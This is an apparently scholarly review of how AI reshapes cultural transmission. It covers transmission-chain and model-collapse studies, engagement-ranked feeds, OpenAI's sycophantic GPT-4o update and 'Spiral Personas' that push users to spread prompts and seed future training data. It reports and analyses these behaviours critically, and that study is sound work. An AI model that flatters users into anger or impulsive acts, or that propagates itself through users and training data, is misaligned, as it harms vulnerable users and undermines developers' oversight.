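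In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) found a more lasting effect with a different design. They placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines trained on the task. Ten cautious moves could earn at most 2,000 points, but a player who first accepted three losses of 50 could earn 2,650. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose one to learn from.

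Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. People kept the strategy through every later generation in nine of the 15 populations and lost it in the other six. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players in each later generation could explain the strategy in writing, so they had understood it as well as copied the moves.

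Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would hardly ever find it themselves, can learn it from one another and can see that it works. Being able to choose a teacher helps with the last condition. Suppose that half of all learners pick up a strategy when taught it. The strategy would survive four generations only 6 per cent of the time with one learner per generation, but 98 per cent of the time if eight people in each generation could all learn from somebody who has it. In the researchers' simulation, machines made no lasting difference if learners picked their teachers at random.

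The experiment shows that such a change is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often to expect one. The researchers had to adjust the task's difficulty because, in pilot versions, people either found the strategy without help or could not pass it on. The machines' influence also weakened. Populations with machines led by about 405 points in the first generation of learners and by 229 in the fourth, although the second figure is too uncertain to show whether the lead would have disappeared.

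The machines also displaced the human founders as teachers. By the last generation, everyone in the populations with machines had learned from a line of teachers that began with a machine, even in the six populations that lost the better strategy. This displacement is harmless in a game with a known best strategy, but it could matter if circumstances change and people need something that only the human founders knew.

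### Why heavy reliance on AI can spread

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, ask what happens to skills over many rounds of learning if AI makes people better and more alike. Their model builds on Henrich's (2004) model, in which everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, by an amount that depends on the average learning error α, but results vary by an amount β, so a few lucky or inventive learners may surpass their teacher.

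The model draws results from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail. If the best teacher has skill z, the average learner reaches about

z − α + 0.58β,

while the best of N learners reaches, on average,

z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

Variety matters much more in the second expression, where the coefficient of β is about 7.5 if N is 1,000, compared with 0.58 in the first. A tool that reduces both α and β can therefore help nearly everyone today while slowing the progress of the best, from whom the next generation will learn.

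Zhong and colleagues compare two ways of using AI. Light users ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while heavy users let AI produce most of the result. In one version, light use cuts the learning error by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent, and heavy use cuts both by half. The table shows how far learners end up above or below their teacher if all 1,000 people use AI in the same way, with these reductions applied to invented starting values of α = 5 and β = 1.

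| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Light | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Heavy | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Ways of using AI also spread by payoff-biased copying, in which people copy the ways that go with greater skill. In a mixed population, everyone learns from the most skilled person, and heavy AI users come closest to matching that person on average. Heavy use therefore takes over, partly because heavy users benefit from breakthroughs that other people make. Once nearly everyone relies heavily on AI, there are fewer breakthroughs to learn from.

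In the runs that Zhong and colleagues illustrate, a population that began with a few heavy AI users was ahead at first, but one that began with a few light users overtook it after 18 generations. A generation here is a round of learning, which could be much shorter than a human generation. With the invented values in the table and everyone using AI from the start, overtaking would take only two rounds, so the figure of 18 is not a forecast.

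Light use of AI can win out over heavy use if people mostly learn from their own group. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups, one without AI, one with a few light users and one with a few heavy users. Without boundaries between the groups, heavy use won. When 85 per cent of encounters were within the group, light use eventually spread to all three through cultural group selection by imitation, because its benefits had time to accumulate before heavy use arrived from outside.

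The 85 per cent figure comes from a single run, and in another analysis the boundary had to be above 90 per cent. The values printed for the single run also give both kinds of use the same reduction in learning error, which may be a misprint, because the model assumes that heavy use reduces it more. The case for strong boundaries is therefore better treated as qualitative.

### What the model leaves out

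The most important assumption is that AI only narrows the results of learning and never adds variation. The machines in the 2025 experiment did add some, as did AlphaGo. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people with AI suggestions gave more varied explanations than people without them. If AI brought heavy users a discovery worth 20 points once every ten rounds, they would gain an average of 2 extra points per round, enough to keep up with the light users in the table. But if light users could learn the same discoveries, they would stay ahead.

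Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up learning. In the example, heavy users would keep pace if they completed two and a half rounds in the time light users needed for one. Zhong and colleagues also concede that their model lacks strong empirical support and that researchers have cited Henrich's original model more often than they have tested it.

The model is hard to apply to norms, mainly because it places everyone on a single scale of skill, where all can recognize the best person. People can usually agree on who won a game of Go, but they agree much less on whose marriage customs are best. A narrower range of norms could still do harm, because communities would have fewer working alternatives to observe and compare.

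Differences between groups may matter most for norms. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other hold a norm, so F_ST is 0.04. If a third of each group starts to follow the advice of the same AI system, which recommends the norm to half of them, the shares move to about 57 and 43 per cent and F_ST falls to 0.018. For competition between groups to spread a norm that disadvantages the individuals who follow it, the group's gain would then have to be about 55 times the individual's loss, instead of 24 times.

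Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training more varied models on more varied data. Using several companies' products may not be enough to preserve variety. Röttger and colleagues tested three systems from different companies in two countries, and all three shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure.

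## How AI changes what is passed on and from whom

When many people take advice from the same AI system, their groups become more alike, even after one round of advice. The effect over many rounds depends on how language models alter what they pass on. Exact copying would only spread existing ideas faster, but if models change texts and opinions in a consistent direction, the changes can add up, whether the next learner is a person or another model.

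### Summaries of summaries

The first experiments reused stories that psychologists had already tested on people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, then gave it the shorter version with the same request. Each of the five experiments had five chains of three steps. In one story, a woman flying to Australia is moved to business class but sits near a man with a nasty cold. The summaries kept bad events about 12 percentage points more often than good ones. They also kept details that fit gender stereotypes 6 points more often than details that did not, and information about social relationships 32 points more often than other information.

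The largest gap, 52 points, was between warnings that a product could injure its user and other statements about the product. People in the original experiments had the same preferences. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's preferences to its training text, which people wrote and chose to repeat, because natural selection can't have given a language model a preference for gossip or danger. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* infers that these biases must also operate in human culture outside the laboratory. That is plausible, but the product warnings are weak evidence for it. The prompt mentioned a friend who wanted to buy the product, and anyone advising a friend about running shoes should mention that they can cause sprained ankles.

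Each step had only one version of the story to work from, so the changes count as reconstruction by the test used earlier for cultural attraction. But a summary also selects among the story's details, and "content bias" is a fair name for that selection.

Most of the change happened in the first step. According to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, three steps are standard in experiments with people and enough to reveal a content bias. They are too few to show what a text would eventually become if models kept passing it on.

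### Where long chains lead

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 texts written by people and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's length, its difficulty, how positive it was and how toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. They then fitted a straight line to the relation between a text's score at the start, x₀, and at the end, x₅₀:

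x₅₀ = I + s x₀.

If s is between 0 and 1, texts with different scores become more alike, and further chains would move them all towards an attractor at I/(1 − s). The strength of the attraction is 1 − s. For example, if texts that start at 0 end at 0.4 and texts that start at 1 end at 0.6, then I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The attractor is at 0.5, and the difference between the texts has shrunk by four fifths.

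Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and measure. Attraction was strongest when the task constrained the output least, as when models continued a text instead of rephrasing it. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Other attractors depended on the model. For example, texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. A company that tested only single replies could therefore choose the wrong model for a long chain.

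However, the straight line can represent only one attractor, and with two of the Llama models, positivity scores gathered around two values.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, in chains of 100 steps. At each step the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text was an invented news report about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 trackable details. About nine survived, and the report shrank from 195 words to about 50. Nearly all the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, at about 5 per cent per step. At that rate no details would have been left by the end, so the surviving nine formed a fairly stable core.

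The name of the city always survived, and the cost of the plan usually did. Quotations and expressions of doubt typically disappeared within one to three steps. Someone who read only the final version would probably learn the planned cost of the renovation but not that a councillor expected it to cost more.

In another study, ten texts stated the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from calling them speculative to calling them a biological certainty. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and all finished near 4.4, so a reader could no longer tell from the tone which authors had been sure.

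The same thing happened to disagreement. A text that described three views on data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one of them. The proportion of texts acknowledging that every approach has drawbacks fell from 100 to 59 per cent. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed views that the model had reworded. The texts became only slightly more likely to recommend a position, but they came to present people's views as a list of factors to consider.

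Gemini's chains also toned down emotion, especially moral anger, whereas ChatGPT's had favoured bad news. Both results could hold for the same model, since a summary can report a disaster calmly. But the instructions and the models differed, so current models may not share all the preferences found in 2023.

These chains probably lose more information than one should expect elsewhere. A model told to share the important parts tends to leave things out, and nobody in the chain could go back to the original report, as newspaper readers and AI systems with a search engine often can. The experiments therefore apply best to material whose source is private, lost or too long for anyone to check.

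### Conventions in groups of models

In a chain, each text has one source, but groups can also settle on a convention that nobody gave them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game played by 24 agents, which are copies of a language model with separate memories. In each round, two agents drawn at random each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games but isn't told how large the group is, and its score depends only on matching its current partner, not on whether the whole group agrees.

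With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, an older Llama model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

An agent that had just matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had just failed nearly always switched to its partner's. That rule alone would not produce a convention, because if an agent using Q met one using M, both would switch, still leaving one Q and one M. The longer memory matters because an agent that has met M several times can keep using M after one failure.

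Memory also explains why groups preferred some letters when individual agents seemed to have no preference. In one test with Llama 3.1 and only the letters Q and M, agents without memories chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By the third game, they chose it at least 56 per cent of the time. The difference appeared mainly after two failures. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each new agreement on M then made M more common in other agents' memories.

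Ashery and colleagues conclude that safety tests on individual models can miss a bias that emerges in groups. This is true of tests in which the model has no history. But the researchers found the cause by giving a single model different histories, so a more thorough test of one model could also have revealed the bias. The model's response to failure was already biased, and that bias began to matter when models interacted in a group.

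They also measured what share of a group must be committed agents, which always use the other letter, to overturn an established convention. Earlier experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Among the models it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. The threshold was lower when the committed agents promoted the letter the model favoured, just as a stronger content bias lowers the threshold for a better practice among conformists. With Llama 3.1, groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

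The range is too wide to support "a small minority can take over" as a general rule. The results also come from an artificial task in which agreeing on any letter is equally good. With a norm about sharing water or punishing theft, some agents would have reasons to resist a change. Groups that mixed several models might also behave differently, because each model could favour a different convention.

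A practice may also be easier to pass on once it has become a convention. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, to name objects for one another. Languages were easier to learn when more of the networks used the same words.

### Platforms where AI agents post

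Researchers can observe AI agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a discussion site for such agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found little sign that the site's agents learned from one another. The average topic of discussion soon stopped changing, but individual posts stayed varied and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and none stayed influential for long.

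*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on the same site for a month and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. It reported that agents responded strongly to social rewards and that they adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities.

The two findings might be compatible. An agent that reads a forum before posting there can copy the forum's style for that post, then write quite differently elsewhere. The forum would have a visible norm and its posts would hold the variant, but the agent would be a poor host because it would not keep the norm after leaving. Researchers could test this by following agents as they move between communities.

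It is also unclear how much of the behaviour on Moltbook is cultural transmission between machines. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which analysed about 185,000 active agents, mentions debates over whether the accounts are AI agents and how far people are involved. Agents built on the same model may also behave alike without having learned anything on the site. The same doubts apply to a study by Riegler and Gautam, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), that found widespread anti-human sentiment in 19,802 posts. If people had told some agents to write such posts, the number of posts would be poor evidence that the sentiment was spreading from agent to agent.

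### Iterated learning

A model can also learn from another model's output through training, which changes the model itself rather than the text in its context. Linguists study a similar process called "iterated learning", in which each generation learns a language from what the previous one said. Learners hear only a sample of the language, so they fill the gaps with their own expectations, and the next generation learns from the result.

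Take a learner who has to work out whether the past tense of "wring" is "wringed" or "wrung". Before hearing either, she considers the regular form 60 per cent likely. She hears one example, from a teacher who uses the wrong form by mistake 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes's rule, she should be 93 per cent confident in the regular form after hearing "wringed" and 14 per cent confident after hearing "wrung". If learners adopt each form with the probability they assign to it, and p is the share who use the regular form, the next generation's share is about

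p′ = 0.22 + 0.63p.

If everyone begins with "wrung", the regular form, "wringed", rises to 22 per cent in one generation, 36 per cent in the next and eventually 60 per cent, the share that learners expected at the start. It would also settle at 60 per cent if everyone had begun with "wringed". The first generation's language eventually has no effect, even though every learner paid attention to her teacher. The equation has the same form as the one for chains of models, and the learners' expectations determine the attractor.

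*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which people passed on an invented language. Each learner had only a weak tendency to make the language more regular, but over several generations all the unpredictable variation disappeared.

### Model collapse as cultural evolution

When developers train each new version of a model on the previous version's output, rare expressions vanish and quality declines. Researchers call this model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that it is iterated learning, with the model's built-in tendencies in the role of the learner's expectations. They tested LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. For each generation, they trained the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous one, so every learner started with the same tendencies.

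With LLaMA-2, irregular English verb forms became 43 per cent less common. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" within three generations, while frequent forms such as "went" lasted much longer. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear.

Random drift, or any other process that keeps losing rare items, would produce much of this. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for a result that only iterated learning predicts. They measured how closely similarity in meaning went with similarity in grammar, which indicates how systematic a language is. Learners who prefer simple patterns should first make a language more systematic and later, if nobody needs to communicate with it, remove useful distinctions too. As predicted, the score rose from 0.41 to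 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31.

The early rise might have come only from the model tidying up messy human text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with text that was already very regular. The score again rose and then fell, but it rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. A rise that small is weak support for the main argument against ordinary collapse, especially with only five runs per condition.

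The filtering experiment is more convincing. When the researchers discarded a random 30 per cent of passages in each generation, the final score was 0.33, about the same as with no filter. When they discarded the 30 per cent that another model rated worst on tests of whether a passage conveyed its content, the score was 0.48. In the Price equation, the unfiltered decline belongs to the transmission term, and filtering by rating adds a covariance term that offsets it. Which variants survive then depends on who sets the test. A filter that rewards clear answers to factual questions does not select for a dialect or an unpopular moral view.

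Developers can train a model on more than its predecessor's output. Guo and colleagues cite research in which adding new output to the earlier data, rather than replacing that data, prevented collapse. Both of their models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the experiment gives little indication of how fast such changes would occur in a large model trained on a mixture of sources.

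Even a partial loss can matter to people. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes translation systems that turned the English "president" into the French masculine *président* more often than the training data justified. When Vanmassenhove and her colleagues trained systems on such translations, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared entirely from the systems' output, though French speakers could still use the word.

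### Changes in people's words

Vanmassenhove also points to a study by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues of words such as "delve" and "crucial" in medical abstracts. The use of these words rose suddenly after chatbots were released to the public, and it rose more than the use of pandemic words had a few years earlier. In the version published in 2025, they estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts from 2024 had passed through a language model. This shows how much text is now written with the help of models, but a scientist who pastes in a paragraph containing "delve" may not have learned to use the word.

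Speech is better evidence of learning than written text is. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 280,000 recorded academic talks on YouTube. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words common in its output, including "delve" and "meticulous", up to about 50 per cent more often than before. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model had edited, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues after a model made them common.

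None of this shows a change in values. A lecturer who says "delve into" can hold the same opinions as one who says "look into". Wording matters more when it marks a distinction, as with *présidentes*, or shows how certain a claim is. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that people rated texts from the end of their chains as more credible and polished than the originals but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them.

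### Changes in people's opinions

Several experiments have measured opinions directly. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey immediately afterwards. This goes further than the finding that AI changes how readers perceive a writer's politics, because the writers themselves answered differently. But the survey was too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

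Other studies measured effects over longer periods. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. In a 2025 study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 British participants, the changes were less durable, with between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remaining a month after the conversation.

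An effect that fades can still be large if people keep having similar conversations. Suppose one conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later. A single conversation would leave a shift of 4 points after a month. With a conversation every month, the shift would eventually reach nearly 17 points just after each one and fall to about 7 just before the next. This assumes that later conversations persuade as well as the first, which they may not. But friends who disagree with a person usually pull in different directions, while a widely used model could push millions of people the same way.

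Opinions are closer to values than vocabulary is, but they can change while values stay the same. The most persuasive conversations in Hackenburg's study were full of factual claims, some of them inaccurate. Someone who stops supporting a housing policy because a conversation with a model convinced her that it raises rents may care about poor tenants as much as before. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to give people the same facts and ask how they weigh one good against another, such as lower rents against a quieter neighbourhood. They would also have to wait much longer than two months before asking again, since the changes that Hanson and Kulveit worry about could take decades.

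A lasting change in one person becomes a cultural change only if others learn it from her. To test whether this happens, researchers could run a transmission chain in which the first participant talks to a model and each later participant talks only to the previous one. Brinkmann and colleagues did something similar with game strategies, but people deciding which moral view to keep have no score to guide them.

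## How AI changes which practices survive

Companies score the posts and chatbot answers in which people come across moral views, though nobody can score the views themselves the way one scores a game strategy. A platform ranks posts by the clicks and replies they are likely to get, and a chatbot company trains its models to give answers that users like. The people who chose these measures did not intend everything that scores well on them.

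### Ranking by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts Twitter picked for each of 806 American users with the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users slightly preferred the picks overall, but they valued the political ones less than the political posts in the chronological feed. Twitter had chosen to promote posts likely to get replies and attention, and angry posts presumably rose because they get plenty of both.

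A post near the top of a feed gets more engagement even if people don't think it is better. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people used a simulated Reddit feed. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of engagement by about 40 per cent, but people did not rate lower posts as noticeably less relevant, trustworthy or well made.

If clicks then raise a post's position, small differences in who clicks can grow. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested this with lists of news articles that changed as people used them. In their model, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like adds 1 + η. A reader who likes a fraction h of the articles she opens therefore adds an average of

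1 + ηh

per click. Suppose that η is 100, and that people with extreme views like 20 per cent of what they open while moderates like 10 per cent. A click by an extreme reader then adds 21 points on average and a click by a moderate only 11. Articles that appeal to extreme readers rise, and moderates on the same side see more of them.

In the experiment, people read more extreme and more polarized news when the ranking strongly rewarded engagement and gave left, right and centre separate lists. The researchers changed both features at once, so only their simulations separate the two effects. They measured what people read, but not what those people believed afterwards.

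*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured users' opinions. The experiment assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

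A likely reason is that the ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. A ranking could therefore keep affecting what people learn after they turn it off. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not observe.

It is hard to tell whether anyone chose the conservative tilt. Elon Musk, who owns X, could have chosen it, but Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, long before he bought the company.

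### Ranking for something else

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 users saw on X over ten days. Seeing more of it made people angrier and sadder straight away. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. One favoured political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from reliable outlets.

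Across all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small change, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. The effects might be larger if a company used such a ranking for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write different posts.

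In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues had a language model label posts on X with 19 basic values, such as pleasure, achievement and caring. Values that concern oneself appeared more strongly in users' ordinary feeds than values that concern others (4.1 against 1.6 on the researchers' scale). When users set sliders for the values they wanted to see, the resulting order of posts had almost no correlation with the platform's own, so engagement is a poor guide to the values people ask for. Ranking may not have caused the imbalance in the ordinary feeds, since people may simply post more about pleasure than about duty.

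Letting users decide has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see, the posts shown were less angry, partisan and hostile. But partisanship and hostility fell mainly because the new order left out posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

### How ChatGPT became too flattering

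In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic (overly flattering or agreeable). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the company gives a model a prompt, scores its answers on several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

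The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI did not give the weights, but some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

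6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 5w,

which means when w is more than a third. If w starts at 20 per cent and two changes each add 10 points, either change alone leaves candour ahead. Both together bring w to 40 per cent, and flattery wins.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

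OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

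OpenAI chose to reward approval, and users picked the answers they liked, but neither was trying to produce a chatbot that fuels anger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the result contradicted the company's published rules for its models.

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the share of users who came back each day and week had become a key measure of success at OpenAI, and it outweighed the judgement of staff. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that managers overruled the team when tests showed users kept returning. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI didn't intend ChatGPT's flattery but had been warned about it.

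The newspaper also reported that nine users in crisis had gone to hospital and three had died. These cases are weak evidence about the update's effects. The teenager Adam Raine, one of the three, died two weeks before its release.

OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it controlled every copy of the model, still had the old version and could see the difference between them. If flattery had increased a little with each of ten updates, testers would not have noticed a sharp contrast. The restored version had also been trained partly on what users liked, so it may have been somewhat flattering too. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It would then be selecting for something other than the measure that caused the trouble, as a breeder does when rejecting a productive but vicious animal.

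### When AI agents do the choosing

An AI agent that books a trip or researches a question must choose which websites to trust and which tools to use. Text can therefore spread because models select it, whether or not a person would have. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found in 2024 that when web pages conflicted, language models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which matter to people, had little effect. In a 2025 study by Kazem Faghih and colleagues, rewording a tool's description without changing the tool could make some models use it more than ten times as often.

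Models may also favour text by other models. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models had a stronger preference than people for products and papers described by a language model. Developers train models to be useful, and probably none of them intended this preference. People can still correct an agent's bad choice if they notice it, such as a poor hotel booking, but they are less likely to notice which sources the agent passed over.

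These experiments tested single choices, so they don't show how much the mix of sources or tools would change over many rounds, as writers and toolmakers adapt to what agents pick.

### Personas that spread between users

A persona is a character that a chatbot maintains in conversation, with its own name, interests and way of speaking. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes personas that encouraged their users to help create more such personas. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o.

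Typically, a user announced that their AI had "awakened" and began posting its manifestos, until the AI was writing nearly everything on the account. Users also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which store the details of one persona so it can continue elsewhere, even on another company's model. Lopez calls these personas Spiral Personas because so many wrote mystically about spirals. Many of the manifestos were openly intended for the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.

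Lopez considers most of these relationships harmful, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs. But she found many harmless ones and says psychosis was the exception. The surge came about three weeks before the flattering update, so that update can't have started it. She suspects an update of 27 March instead.

Lopez's evidence comes from people who chose to post about their AI. Users whose personas never suggested posting would probably be missing from it, so these personas would appear to promote their own spread even if very few did. No one knows how many ChatGPT users had similar conversations in private. Lopez lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group, these may only be traits of people who post in such forums.

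Similar personas may also have arisen independently. Lopez believes that GPT-4o produced them without any seed, which would be cultural attraction, as in the chains of models whose texts converged. One could test how much the seeds matter by giving the same model either seeds or ordinary opening messages and comparing how often a Spiral Persona appears.

### Why a persona's good intentions are not enough

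In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas, who wrote about gradual disempowerment with Kulveit, assumes that the personas do spread and asks what the biology of parasites would then predict. Lopez treats the persona as the agent, but Douglas argues that it is more like a symptom. In his view, an underlying pattern of information is being copied, and it can exist in both models and people, rather like a virus.

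Two AI personas might both sincerely wish their users well, if a persona can be sincere, but only one asks its user to post its opening prompt so that others can have the same comfort. That prompt will become more common, whether or not it improves people's lives, and the persona's kindness may be one reason people share it. As with the Polynesian boatbuilder, an intention can be real without explaining why something spread. Checking personas for deception would therefore miss some harmful patterns. A persona's kindness is weak evidence about what happens to its users, though it isn't suspicious in itself.

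Douglas expects the amount of harm to depend on how a pattern spreads.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm it can do and still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | To keep coming back | Little |
| Posts on forums | To stay well enough to post | More |
| Text in training data | To upload it once | A great deal |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit |

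The last row applies Kulveit's argument about hosts to a particular case, though Douglas is unsure whether patterns that spread only between AI systems would become harmful. He also notes that dramatic harm could help a pattern spread on forums, because a user's breakdown attracts attention.

### Predictions for late 2026

Douglas made four predictions. He expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread, and to differ by platform and audience. He expected features that help a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity or campaigning for AI rights, to become more common, while spirals and alchemical symbols came and went. If companies began to suppress the personas, he expected subtler versions to appear within months. He was least sure of his fourth prediction, that cases would divide into very harmful and nearly harmless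 ones, with fewer in between.

He also said what would count against his view. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, selection among them was probably weak. If individual personas regularly used several routes at once, the comparison with parasites would be less useful, because parasites tend to specialize. If evasive personas appeared, he wanted to know whether they looked more like products of careful reasoning than like the few survivors of many failed versions. He allowed that strains might take longer to separate if few people were affected, but accepted that the comparison would then predict little.

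Researchers have not established whether the strains have separated since. Different personas on Reddit and Discord would not be enough to show it, because the two sites attract different people and each user influences their own chatbot. Researchers would have to trace which prompts came from which, and show that versions suited to one route had displaced others there. The prediction about harm is even harder to check from public posts, because Douglas expects that nobody hears about the harmless cases. A random sample of conversations would help, but only the AI companies could provide one.

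### Whether human welfare counts for less

To say that human welfare is losing weight, one has to compare two periods. Suppose that a variant's growth depends on how well it holds attention, A, and how good it is for the people who hold it, W:

growth = aA + bW.

Welfare has less influence on which practices survive if b falls relative to a. Newspapers and gossips also rewarded anger and scandal, so the spread of a harmful post today does not show that this has happened. Experiments that compare a ranked feed with a plain one come closest to a useful test. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by engagement gave more prominence to anger and to political posts that users valued less. This is decent evidence that ranking moved political content away from what people say they want.

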